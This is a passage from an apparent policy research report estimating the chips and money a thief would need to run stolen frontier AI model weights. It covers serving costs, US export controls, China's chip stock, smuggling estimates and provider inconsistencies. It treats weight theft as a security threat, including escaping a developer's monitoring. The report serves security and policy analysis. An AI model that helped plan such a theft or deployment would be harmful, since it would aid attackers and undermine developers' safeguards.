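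Each user's reply slows down as the operator adds more sessions. *InferenceX Articles*, which report continuous tests by the chip-research firm SemiAnalysis, describe one configuration in which raising the speed of each session from about 25 to 260 tokens a second cut each chip's output from about 5,900 tokens a second to 200. A thief who can accept slow replies therefore needs far fewer chips than a company whose customers expect fast ones.

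### What operators achieve in practice

In early 2025, DeepSeek published the most detailed account of a large service. *DeepSeek-V3 / R1 Reasoning System Overview* (DeepSeek AI Insights, 2025) reproduces the figures, which cover 24 hours at the end of February. DeepSeek ran its V3 and R1 models on an average of 1,814 H800 chips, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China, and on 2,224 at the busiest time. The models took in 608 billion tokens, more than half of them from a cache on disk, and wrote 168 billion. At an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, the chips cost $87,072 for the day.

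That comes to 52 cents per million tokens written, including the cost of processing the input. RAND's estimate of half a cent per thousand tokens, or $5 per million, was about ten times higher. Analytics Vidhya's *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6* (2025) reports that each user received 20 to 22 tokens a second, which implies that DeepSeek was writing about 93,000 replies at any moment, or 51 per chip. A thief would need comparable traffic to get near 52 cents per million tokens.

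Other operators have reached similar results. DeepSeek's chips each generated about 1,850 tokens a second while producing text, based on figures in Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism*. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) reports about 2,800 tokens a second per chip for an outside team running the same kind of model on 96 H100s.

Huawei's results are more relevant to a Chinese thief who can't get enough Nvidia chips. Its CloudMatrix384 system links 384 of its own Ascend 910C chips. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) reports that each chip generated 1,943 tokens a second with DeepSeek-R1, slightly more than DeepSeek achieved on an H800, while every session received at least 20 tokens a second. Chips assigned to process input handled 6,688 tokens a second each. When the engineers required more than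 three times the speed per session, output fell to 538 tokens a second per chip. Huawei measured its own product under test conditions, while DeepSeek's daily totals come from real traffic, so the comparison probably overstates Huawei's relative performance. The results still suggest that Chinese chips can run a large mixture-of-experts model efficiently once engineers have adapted it to them.

Agents need more hardware than chats do. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures how many agents a system can run at once without becoming too slow. Its benchmark, AA-AgentPerf, replays recorded sessions of coding agents, and according to NVIDIA, the average request contains about 27,000 tokens. Running DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a 2026 open-weight model, at a target of 30 tokens a second, a GB300 supported 57.5 agents and an H200 supported 1.4.

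NVIDIA has an interest in making its new chips look far better than its old ones. The Russian news report *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) says Epoch AI calculated that a GB300 has only eight times the capacity of an H200 for long agent sessions, compared with 41 times in the benchmark. But it also says that a GB300 reached only about half its calculated output when Epoch AI checked the method on another model, so the calculation isn't a safe guide either. Part of the benchmark gap comes from the links between chips. In results collected in *AA-AgentPerf and the Infrastructure Bottleneck* (Vaughan, 2026), a full GB300 rack supported about three times as many agents per megawatt as a single server of the closely related B300 chip.

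These differences make H100-equivalents an unreliable measure of what a thief can run. The H100 and H200 count equally because they have the same peak calculating speed, but the H200 has more memory. With a target of 50 tokens a second per session, each H200 handled 982 tokens a second, including input, in SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek R1 on H200*, while each H100 handled 74 in SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek R1 on H100*. This is probably because R1 at 8 bits takes up 671 gigabytes and a server of eight H100s holds only 640, so the operator has to spread the model over at least two servers. Without the speed target, and with each chip at its most productive settings, the H200 handles about twice as many tokens as the H100. Li's (2026) *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* therefore proposes an index that also accounts for memory and communication between chips.

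### Five sessions, 30,000 agents and 100 million users

The table gives estimates of what it would take to run the example model at three scales. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that about 30,000 agents were running at once on its most-used internal research and engineering platform, so the middle row corresponds to a leading laboratory's own use. The figures exclude staff, networking and failed attempts.

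| Use | Assumptions | Chips | Rent per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five sessions | 8-bit weights; 30 tokens a second each, day and night; $2.05 per H200-hour | 8 H200s | $144,000 |
| 30,000 agents | As many agents per chip as DeepSeek-V4-Pro in AA-AgentPerf; $3 per GB300-hour or $2.05 per H200-hour | 520 GB300s or 21,400 H200s | $14 million or $385 million |
| 100 million users | Ten requests a day each; 1,000 tokens written per request; DeepSeek's mix of input and daily peak; $2 per H800-hour | 18,000 H800s | $310 million |

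The H200 price is SemiAnalysis' listed retail rate. For the GB300, the table uses the B300 retail rate from SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek R1 on B300*, but a full rack might cost more.

A small criminal group could afford five sessions on a server that costs about $12,000 a month, or half that if the group uses the 4-bit version on four chips. Together the sessions would write about 13 million tokens a day, at roughly $30 per million. That is nearly 60 times DeepSeek's cost. It is also what OpenAI was charging for GPT-5.5 in May 2026, judging by the price comparison in Epoch AI's study. OpenAI charges separately for input, so running the stolen model would still be cheaper for heavy agent use. But if the group used its server for only two hours a day, each token would cost twelve times as much. A group of this size gains little money from stealing the model, but it escapes the developer's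 monitoring and restrictions, or gets access to a model that isn't for sale.

A model with 5 trillion weights would need three to five servers to run the same five sessions, which would cost about $35,000 to $59,000 a month. Some criminal groups could pay that too, but coordinating several servers takes more skill.

For 30,000 agents, the hardware needed depends heavily on the type of chip. The 520 GB300s amount to about 1,300 H100-equivalents and would use around half a megawatt, while the H200s amount to 21,400 H100-equivalents and would use more than 11 megawatts. If Epoch AI's ratio of eight is more accurate than the benchmark, the thief would need about 4,200 H200s, at $75 million a year. Almost no criminal group could afford even that, but a large AI company could spare the chips from other work.

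These figures may be far too low for a real frontier model. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) estimates that the chips manufacturers could produce from 2025 to 2027 would support about 1.9 billion agents running DeepSeek V4 Pro. For frontier models on the same hardware, Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates only 33 million to 171 million agents. At that rate, a GB300 would support about one to five frontier agents, and 30,000 agents would need roughly 5,800 to 30,000 chips, at $150 million to $790 million a year. Epoch AI based its estimate partly on the cost of an agent's working hour, so the true requirement is lower if that cost includes the developers' profit margins.

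The third estimate scales up DeepSeek's service. A hundred million users who each make ten requests a day would receive a trillion tokens, about six times as many as DeepSeek's models generated in a day. The example model also uses 50 billion weights per token, compared with 37 billion for DeepSeek's, so the estimate adds a further third to the hardware needed. Based on Huawei's test results, the same traffic would require about 14,000 Ascend chips, or 38 CloudMatrix systems.

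Newer Nvidia chips would again reduce the number. Epoch AI estimates that a rack of 72 GB200s could generate 400,000 tokens a second with Kimi K2.6, even with 8,000 tokens of input for every 1,000 generated. After an adjustment for the heavier model, 56 racks with about 4,000 chips would be enough, and renting them at $3 per chip per hour would cost around $105 million a year. Real output could well be half the estimate, which would double the cost. Programming, or long reasoning before an answer, would take many times more than 1,000 tokens per request.

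A state-backed lab might never want to run such a service. It could give the stolen model to a few thousand of its own researchers and keep its existing model for the public. This would also attract less attention.

### Ord's argument that heavy inference devalues the weights

The philosopher Toby Ord argued in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) that stolen weights could become less valuable as models do more calculation for each answer. Developers can improve results either by training a model for longer or by using more inference, letting it generate more text for each problem. Ord suggested a rule of thumb that ten times as much inference improves results about as much as five times as much training.

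A thief doesn't pay to train the model but has to pay for inference on every task.

Ord considered a scenario in which training remains at about the level of GPT-4, while the inference spent on each task grows a hundredfold. Stealing the weights would save a thief only the cost of training a GPT-4-level model, which Ord assumed was falling about fourfold each year. GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million to train, so the saving would shrink to about $20 million after one year and $5 million after two. The thief would still have to pay for the extra inference, which Ord expected to cost much more than the training if the model ran at close to the scale of a leading commercial service.

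A small group running the five-session server could generate 13 million tokens a day, enough for 13,000 answers of 1,000 tokens each. If each task takes a million tokens, the server can complete only 13 a day, and each takes more than nine hours. At $30 per task, that might still be worthwhile for someone who needs a few valuable answers, but it would rule out almost any use that depends on volume.

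Ord presented the plateau in training as one possible future. He also considered another, in which developers use the extra inference for training. A model works on problems at great length, and the developer then trains it, or a successor, to produce the improved results directly. DeepMind used this method for AlphaGo Zero, a program that played the board game Go. The weights then contain the benefit of that computation, and a thief does not have to repeat it. In this future, heavier use of inference would make the weights more valuable.

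*Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, by the safety research group Redwood Research, questions how far the first scenario describes recent progress. A model may use more tokens because it now completes larger tasks, which would also take a person longer. Redwood Research thinks that most recent progress probably doesn't come from unsustainable growth in inference. If so, running a stolen model may have become more expensive mainly because the thief gets more work out of it.

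Ord's way of valuing the theft also overlooks differences between thieves. The cost of training a similar model is a fair measure for a laboratory that could train one, but many thieves couldn't do so at any price. A laboratory that already serves a large model of its own would pay for much of the inference anyway. If it switched its chips to a stolen model of similar size, its running costs would hardly change and the quality of the work would improve. Heavy inference therefore reduces the value of a theft most for thieves with few chips.

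### Falling prices and who benefits from them

In a later post, Ord argued that reinforcement learning improves models largely by teaching them to make good use of longer outputs, which leaves users with a lasting cost. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) argues in response that the burden exists but may not last. The cost of reaching a fixed level of capability falls very roughly five- to tenfold each year. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to solve 27 per cent of FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Its tokens were more expensive, so the total cost fell only about threefold in those eight months, equivalent to about fivefold in a year.

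Epoch AI acknowledged that very small models may never make good general agents, and that small models trained to imitate larger ones tend to do better on benchmarks than in other work. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found that the price of a given benchmark result had fallen fast, but that much of the improvement in the best results had required models that cost more to run. A thief who steals the best available model will usually get one that is expensive to run.

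A thief would get only some of these savings. Better serving software and cheaper chips reduce the cost of running any model, including a stolen one. But much of the decline comes from new models that are smaller or reach an answer in fewer tokens, and these don't make a stolen model cheaper to run. The GPT-5.2 result would not have lowered costs for someone with a stolen copy of o4-mini. The thief could distill the stolen model into a smaller one, but that requires some of the skills and computing power that the theft was supposed to make unnecessary.

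The same decline makes the stolen model obsolete sooner. If matching its capability costs a tenth as much after a year, buyers may be able to legally get equivalent work from a newer model for less than the thief spends on chips. Epoch AI's reply weakens Ord's claim that inference costs are a lasting burden, but it supports his conclusion that stolen weights lose value, at least for thieves who only want cheap answers. A thief who needs secrecy or freedom from restrictions would still have reason to keep the old model, unless an equally good open-weight model appears.

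Access to new hardware will affect how much of the saving a thief gets. Epoch AI calculates that Nvidia's next system, Vera Rubin, should handle about 2.2 times as many agent requests per chip as the GB300, according to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза*. A laboratory limited to older chips by export controls would miss this improvement while its competitors' costs fell.

Chip rents may not keep falling. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the world's capacity for inference was growing about 3.4-fold a year and the demand for tokens about tenfold, though it called the estimates highly uncertain. If demand outruns supply, large models will become more expensive to run for anyone who rents chips. A thief who already owns chips would avoid the higher rents, but couldn't use those chips for other work while they ran the stolen model.

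## Estimates of the computing power rivals can use

At the end of 2025, China probably had AI chips equivalent to about 1.8 million H100s (1.8 million H100e) on its territory, and its companies rented perhaps another million H100e abroad. Either figure could be off by a factor of nearly two. These chips are spread among many owners and most are already in use, so a laboratory that received a stolen model could use only a small part of the total.

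### US chip controls from 2022 to 2026

The US Commerce Department first restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) set limits on how fast a chip could calculate and exchange data with other chips, which ruled out Nvidia's A100 and H100. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which calculated about as fast but exchanged data with other chips more slowly. BIS barred those too in October 2023. Nvidia then designed the H20 for China, which has about 15 per cent of the H200's calculating speed but very fast memory.

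In April 2025 the Commerce Department began to require licences for the H20 as well. It lifted the restriction in July, but China then curbed imports of the chip, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026).

President Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* lists the conditions that followed in January. Nvidia could not export more than half of what it shipped to US customers to China. The chips also had to pass independent tests in the United States and faced a 25 per cent tariff on the way to China.

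Few H200s reached China. *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) reported in July that more Chinese buyers had licences but deliveries were still negligible. By November, about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large imports, according to *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, a Reuters story published by CNA. Several major internet companies had each received about 10,000. Beijing wants Chinese firms to depend less on American technology, and officials had reportedly told them to use H200s for training and Chinese chips for inference where possible.

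On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping licensed chips of the Hopper generation, which includes the H200, to China. She gave no reason. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* reports that Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion of these chips to China in the previous quarter. That seems too little to account for the stockpile in Hong Kong. Going by prices Reuters reported, a server with eight H200s cost about $300,000 in mainland China in late 2025, so $2.4 billion would pay for roughly 64,000 chips. Nvidia presumably charges less than a Chinese dealer, but not as little as a tenth of the dealer's price. Either Nvidia booked most of the sales in other quarters, or it did not book them at all, or the stockpile is smaller than Reuters' two sources believed.

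The halt may not last. Jensen Huang, the loudest advocate of exports to China, lost his job as Nvidia's chief executive in November, but Trump soon helped to reinstate him.

### The new rule on renting chips abroad

Chinese companies could also rent restricted chips in other countries. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS had long advised that export rules did not cover selling computing capacity as a service, because the provider ships nothing to the user. In mid-November, BIS (2026) announced a rule to close this gap, effective November 19.

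The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre that gives companies from China or other arms-embargoed countries access to more than a set amount of computing power, equal to about 750 H100s according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*. Data centres that already exceed the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that exports of such chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil now also need licences, with an exception for American companies.

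BIS will consider applications case by case, so Chinese companies may keep some of their rented chips. The rule could also face legal challenges. WilmerHale points out that BIS had supported a bill to give it authority over remote access, apparently because it thought existing law was insufficient.

The same rule formally abolished the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which the government had never enforced. This removed a category of export controls on the weights of certain AI models. The change makes no difference to thieves, because they were unlikely to apply for an export licence anyway.

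Someone who only wants to run a stolen model could run many agents without exceeding the new limit. By the benchmark in the previous section, 750 H200s would support about 1,000 agents. The limit applies to a single data centre or to several that operate as one. Large-scale training needs closely connected chips, but separate copies of a model can run at unconnected sites. A customer could therefore probably stay below the limit at each site and still run several thousand agents. A criminal group that rents one server is far below the limit.

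### ChinaTalk's count of 2.8 million

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, which the newsletter published in April 2026, adds up four sources of computing power.

| Source of chips | Median estimate (H100e) | 90% range (H100e) | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 | Chipmakers' sales |
| Smuggling | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 | Criminal cases, press reports and simulation |
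| Chinese production | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 | Company reports and shipment estimates |
| Rental abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 | Reports on data centres and simulation |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million | |

The figure for legal imports is the most reliable, because public companies sold the chips and reported their revenue. The H20 accounts for almost half of that figure. Huawei dominates Chinese production, with about 600,000 Ascend 910B and 650,000 Ascend 910C chips, together equivalent to 700,000 H100e. Alibaba, Baidu, Cambricon and others supplied the rest. ChinaTalk did not subtract chips that have burned out, and considered it unclear whether Chinese chips perform as well as their makers claim.

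ChinaTalk's estimate for rented chips is little more than an informed guess. ChinaTalk assigned a plausible range to each known cluster, including a large one that Oracle operates for ByteDance in Johor, Malaysia, and then added a multiplier for unreported clusters. A later estimate of rented chips' share of China's AI computing power is lower, at 24 per cent compared with ChinaTalk's 36 per cent. It comes from an October 2026 report by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, cited in Mint's *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI*.

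A second ChinaTalk analyst, Nick Corvino, independently estimated how many chips China would need to train and serve its models, and also arrived at roughly 2.8 million H100e. The two estimates can easily agree by luck, however, because ChinaTalk claims only to be right within an order of magnitude.

Rented chips are also the ones a state-backed lab would least want to use for a stolen model, because it would have to copy the weights onto machines that a foreign company controls, where the operator or American investigators might discover them. The chips inside China, about 1.8 million H100e by ChinaTalk's count, are therefore a better measure of what such a thief could use. The new rule might increase that number and reduce the number of rented chips. Mint suggests that data centres in Malaysia may lose their Chinese customers, and that the crackdown could set off a rush to smuggle the hardware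 into China.

### How many chips smugglers have delivered

ChinaTalk based its estimate of smuggling in 2024 on work by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. It simulated smuggling in 2025 using press reports and criminal cases. A single case, in which US prosecutors accused people at the server maker Supermicro of diverting chips worth about $2.5 billion, raised ChinaTalk's median for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e.

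Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* estimated the flow of diverted chips to China from both ends. On the export side, it started with indictments and press investigations that together alleged the diversion of about 157,000 chips, equivalent to 282,000 H100e. It lowered this total to account for false allegations and chips that never reached China, then raised it to account for undetected cases. The resulting median estimate was about 530,000 H100e through the end of 2025.

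On the Chinese side, Epoch AI multiplied the number of dealers by the number of chips each might sell. For 2024 it assumed 38 to 150 dealers, each selling roughly 200 to 12,000 chips a year. It also allowed for buyers who bypass dealers. The median for both years was about 700,000 H100e. Epoch AI combined the two results into a median of 660,000, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

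Both methods depend on quantities that nobody has measured. Epoch AI assumed that about a quarter of diverted chips are discovered, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, but allowed for a range of 10 to 80 per cent. Almost nine-tenths of the alleged diversion comes from two cases, Supermicro and the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed. The Supermicro indictment explicitly alleges that servers worth $510 million reached China, a fifth of the total in that case.

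Epoch AI's median estimate is almost 50% higher than ChinaTalk's, partly because it counts more chips (466,000, against ChinaTalk's 378,000). Most of the remaining difference comes from Epoch AI's assumption that smugglers handled more of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, each of which counts for about 2.5 H100e. Smuggled chips may be less useful than either total implies, because Nvidia would not service a large cluster of them.

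### Why the published shares differ

Estimates of China's share of the world's AI computing power range from about 5 per cent to 14 per cent, mostly because they count different things. Epoch AI writes that the smuggled chips it has documented, equivalent to almost 300,000 H100s, equal a quarter of what China has imported legally or made itself. China's legal and domestic chips therefore total about 1.2 million H100 equivalents, out of 20 to 22 million worldwide.

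| What the estimate includes | H100e | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports and Chinese chips (Epoch AI) | 1.2 million | 5 to 6% |
| The same, plus smuggled chips (Epoch AI) | 1.9 million | about 9% |
| All chips inside China (ChinaTalk) | 1.8 million | about 9% |
| The same, plus chips rented abroad (ChinaTalk) | 2.8 million | 14% |

The first row comes from Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, which assigns chips to the companies that own them and leaves out smuggled ones. On that basis, China has only about 5 per cent of the world's AI computing power.

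A newer estimate in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, from October 2026, uses customs records and production data. It puts about 10 per cent of the AI computing power added since 2022 in China, including Chinese chips, and 72 per cent in the United States. Customs records may capture some smuggled chips. In 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI found this gap consistent with about $3 billion of smuggling.

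The two estimates for chips inside China are very close, but they aren't independent, because ChinaTalk took much of its data on Nvidia and Huawei from Epoch AI. As a rough check, a reader's comment below ChinaTalk's article cites a Chinese government speech that put the country's AI computing power at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. A petaflop is a quadrillion calculations a second, and an H100 runs at about one petaflop with 16-bit numbers and two with 8-bit numbers. The official figure equals about 1.6 million H100e if officials counted in 16 bits, and half that if they counted in 8.

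### What H100-equivalents hide about inference

Because H100-equivalents ignore memory bandwidth, they understate how useful China's stock is for inference, mainly because of the H20.

China bought about 1.5 million H20s before April 2025. Each counts as 0.15 of an H100, so together they add only 224,000 H100e. But an H20 can read 4 terabytes per second from its memory, compared with 3.35 for an H100. Measured by memory bandwidth, the H20s equal about 1.8 million H100s, the same number as the H100e total for all AI chips inside China.

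The higher number overstates the H20's performance, since processing long inputs and serving many sessions at once also require fast calculation. ChinaTalk still judged the H20 arguably better than the H100 for inference. The United States considered the H20 safe to sell because it was poor for training, but it may be one of China's best assets for running a stolen model.

Grunewald also forecast that in 2026 China would acquire chips equivalent to about 320,000 of Nvidia's B300s, or roughly 800,000 H100e. His 90 per cent range was 150,000 to 600,000 B300s.

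He assumed that legally imported H200s would make up about 60 per cent of the total, which would take about 480,000 chips. These would equal about 190,000 B300s in calculating speed and about 290,000 in memory bandwidth. If six companies received 10,000 H200s each, only 60,000 arrived, an eighth of the number he assumed. Reuters also reported small shipments through intermediaries but gave no quantities. Even the import approvals that officials discussed with Chinese companies in July might have covered fewer than 200,000 chips.

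Huawei may have made up for much of the shortfall. Grunewald expected its chips to provide about a quarter of the total, or 200,000 H100e, while Epoch AI later estimated Huawei's output for the year at more than four times that. China's total calculating speed for 2026 could therefore be close to his forecast. The new chips would probably be less useful for inference than the ones he expected, because about half of Huawei's chips have slow memory.

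China may also receive many weaker chips. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, which comply with US export rules, for over $35 billion. Reuters did not report how many had arrived. Graphics cards usually lack fast links to one another, so they suit small models better than frontier models that must run across many chips.

### Huawei's output and its shortage of memory

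Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, nearly twice as many as in 2025. They amount to 880,000 H100e, less than 4 per cent of the 23 million that Nvidia will ship. Huawei makes a quarter as many chips as Nvidia, and on average each has about a seventh of the calculating power. (Epoch AI used total processing power for this comparison instead of 8-bit speed, so the figures don't quite match the other totals here.)

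High-bandwidth memory (HBM), which sits next to the processor and supplies it with data, limits how many good chips Huawei can make. Its 2026 output consists of four groups:

- 750,000 Ascend 950PR chips with a slower type of memory that Chinese factories can make in quantity. They can read 1.6 terabytes a second, less than half as much as an H100. Huawei intends them for processing input, the stage of inference that depends least on memory.
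- 430,000 Ascend 910C chips with foreign HBM from an old stockpile or from smugglers.
- 240,000 Ascend 950DT chips with Chinese HBM. These can read 4 terabytes a second.
- 80,000 more 950DT chips with smuggled HBM.

Chinese firms built up their stockpile of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) before US controls on it took effect in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects it to run out in 2026. Huawei will then depend on Chinese suppliers and smugglers. With Chinese HBM alone, its annual output would reach the equivalent of about 1 million Nvidia H100 chips by 2028, roughly 1 per cent of Nvidia's output. Even if Huawei could smuggle ten times as much HBM as it got from Chinese suppliers, its output would reach only about 11 per cent of Nvidia's. Epoch AI is less certain about 2030, when very rapid growth in Chinese memory production might allow Huawei to make the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100s a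 year.

Huawei's small share of world production matters a great deal if China wants to train better models than the United States, but less if it wants to run a stolen one, because the number of chips needed to run a model doesn't depend on how many the victim has. If half of Huawei's 2026 output failed to perform as advertised, the rest would still amount to 440,000 H100e.

Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia shows how much computing power one Chinese company can concentrate in one place. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that it held Ascend chips equivalent to 81,000 Nvidia H100s in August 2026, up from 19,000 in June 2025, at a cost of $6.4 billion. Epoch AI based this on company disclosures and satellite images showing when each building's cooling fans began to turn. It expected another building to bring the total to 104,000 by the end of the year.

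Horinger has only 7 per cent of the computing power of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee. In theory it could still run 30,000 agents on a frontier model, which would take 14,500 to 75,000 H100e by the higher estimates in the previous section. It might manage fewer, because those estimates assume newer Nvidia chips, and engineers would first have to adapt the model to Huawei's chips.

### Chips that are already busy

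Chinese companies have few idle chips for a new model. Caixin's *Computing Shortage Forces Chinese AI Firms to Ration Services* (2026) reported in April that major developers and cloud providers were slowing services, limiting access and raising prices because demand for coding assistants had outgrown the supply of chips.

An AI-generated digest that Caixin publishes with the article gives three examples. In January, Zhipu cut sales of its coding subscription to 20 per cent of their earlier level. DeepSeek had an outage of nearly twelve hours in March. Alibaba's Qwen unit suspended non-essential work over the Spring Festival holiday to free chips for training. The Qwen example also shows that a company can move chips between tasks when its managers consider one urgent.

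The shortage had not eased by the autumn. At the end of October, dealers in mainland China were asking more than $900,000 for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. Servers with Blackwell chips cost over 20 million yuan, or about $3 million.

A shortage of chips makes a stolen model harder to use but doesn't prevent its use. A laboratory could replace the model it serves to customers with the stolen one, using the same chips, but customers and competitors would notice the sudden improvement, and the victim might recognise its own model in the answers. If the laboratory kept the model secret, it would have to take chips away from paying customers or its own research. It would probably do so if the stolen model made its researchers much more productive, but probably not if the model was only slightly better than its own.

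### From a national stock to one laboratory

No single laboratory can use China's whole stock. The 1.8 million H100e belong to competing internet companies, cloud providers, Huawei and many smaller owners. The stock also includes many types of chip, from old A100s to smuggled Blackwells, and an operator can't easily combine different types to run one copy of a large model.

The computing power available for a stolen model could be much smaller than the national total. Suppose one large company owns a tenth of the chips inside China, or 180,000 H100e. If it could spare a tenth of those without serious damage to its business, 18,000 H100e would be available for the stolen model, or 1 per cent of the national stock. If the government ordered it to hand over half, 90,000 would be available, or 5 per cent. The tenth spared and the half handed over are both assumptions.

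Some capable laboratories have much less computing power than that. DeepSeek served its models to the public in early 2025 with about 2,000 H800 chips, roughly a thousandth of the present stock. A laboratory of that size could run a stolen model for its own staff, but it would need help from the state or a cloud company to do much more.

Individual American developers have far more computing power than individual Chinese laboratories. Epoch AI estimates that, at the end of 2025, xAI alone had about as much as smugglers had brought into China, or about a third of all the computing power in the country. A Chinese laboratory with a stolen copy could therefore use a model as good as the victim's, but could not run as many copies of it.

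The Chinese government could narrow that gap by pooling chips from several companies. It already decides which firms may import H200s and has told them what to use the chips for, so it has some of the control it would need. But pooling the chips would disrupt services that millions of people use, and engineers at each company would learn that an unusual model had appeared.

### Russia, Iran and North Korea

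The estimates so far all concern China. Epoch AI's customs data give only a very loose upper limit on how much computing power other rivals could have. If 72 per cent of AI computing power has gone to the United States and 10 per cent to China, then Russia, Iran and North Korea share the remaining 18 per cent with Europe, Japan, the Gulf states and everyone else.

The new limit on rented chips applies to all three countries. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that the rule also covers a customer elsewhere that trains or provides models for firms based in a restricted country. The rule does not apply below the limit of 750 H100s, although other sanctions may forbid the deal. A front company that hides its owners could get around both the rule and the sanctions.

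Total national stocks matter less for these countries, because one successful purchase could be enough to run a stolen model. According to Epoch AI, a dealer in the Chinese grey market told *The New York Times* in 2024 about an order of 2,000 chips. 2,000 H200s would support about 2,800 agents on a large open-weight model, or fewer on a frontier model. At dealers' asking prices in October 2026, the servers would cost about $225 million, between a quarter and just over half of what North Korea allegedly invests in cyber operations.

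## Observed difficulty of serving another developer's model

A thief with enough chips still has to get an unfamiliar model working on them. Open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights, provide evidence of how hard that is. Many companies download the same files and sell access to the model, so differences between their services mostly reflect how well, or how cheaply, each company runs it. Companies that specialise in running other developers' models usually get good results within days or weeks, though with help that a thief might not have.

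### Same weights, different results

Moonshot AI's *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* (2025) explains that the company built a public test because its open-weight model Kimi K2 performed inconsistently across providers and customers had no easy way to check. The test focuses on tool calls, the requests a model writes to have other software run a search or execute code. Each request must follow an exact format, or the software can't carry it out. According to EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier*, the test sends a provider conversations that Moonshot has already run through its own service, then compares the two services on when the model called a tool and what it wrote.

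Moonshot's own service made 1,286 tool calls in 4,000 requests, all valid. A faster version made 1,301, so small differences mean little. Some other providers did far worse. Chaudhary reports in a blog post that similarity to the official service was as low as about 50 per cent in earlier rounds, although results had since improved. The routing service OpenRouter now offers an option to send requests only to the providers with the most accurate tool calls.

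Moonshot sells access to Kimi K2 itself, so it benefits when competitors look unreliable, but independent testers also found large differences between providers. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* compared providers on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions. According to The Decoder, the best of 15 providers scored around 80 per cent with the Chinese open-weight model GLM-4.6, and the worst scored below 40. Epoch AI counted a question as wrong if the provider kept returning errors after several attempts, so part of this gap comes from overloaded services rather than bad answers. Other providers cut replies off before the model had finished. Providers were also noticeably worse at serving GLM-4.6 than older models such as Qwen3, which matters because a thief would usually be dealing with a new model.

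Simple mistakes can be quick to fix. *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers* (Willison, 2025) reproduces Artificial Analysis' results for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b on a mathematics competition. Six providers each had a median score of 93.3 per cent, while Microsoft's Azure had 80 per cent. Azure was running an old version of vLLM, a free serving program, which ignored the setting for how much reasoning the model should do. Five days after Willison's first post, Azure had caught up with the leaders, but Amazon had not, scoring 80 per cent. The lowest score, 36.7 per cent, came from a company that sells heavily compressed models, so it wasn't really serving the same weights.

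Compression is a general problem with these comparisons. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) warns that a provider may compress or fine-tune a model and still sell it under the original name. Some differences between services are also harmless. *DiFR* (2025) compared five public services running Meta's small Llama 3.1 8B and found that their outputs varied substantially. Two of the services used an older version of the chat template, the format that marks who is speaking in a conversation. Using the older version changes the answers but doesn't necessarily make them worse.

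Some providers accept lower quality to save money. *Token Arena* (Gao, Wang and Yu, 2026) measured 19 services running gpt-oss-120b. The six that stored numbers in 8 bits scored 9 points lower on a mathematics test than the 13 that used 16 bits. Overall quality varied by less than 5 points out of 100, whereas speed varied twelvefold. Much of the difference in speed presumably comes from hardware, since some providers use chips designed for fast replies.

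Artificial Analysis (2026) runs a model's official weights according to the developer's instructions and measures how closely each provider matches the results. In August 2026 most providers of DeepSeek V4 Pro matched this reference within the margin of error, but results for two other models varied more. Some providers of gpt-oss-120b scored 22 per cent on tool calls, compared with 37 per cent for the reference, because they formatted or read the calls differently. The GLM-5.2 providers with the tightest limits on reply length scored half the reference score or less on a set of hard science questions. A thief could remove such a limit by changing a setting, though each answer would then take more chip time.

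### How Kimi K2 failed on standard software

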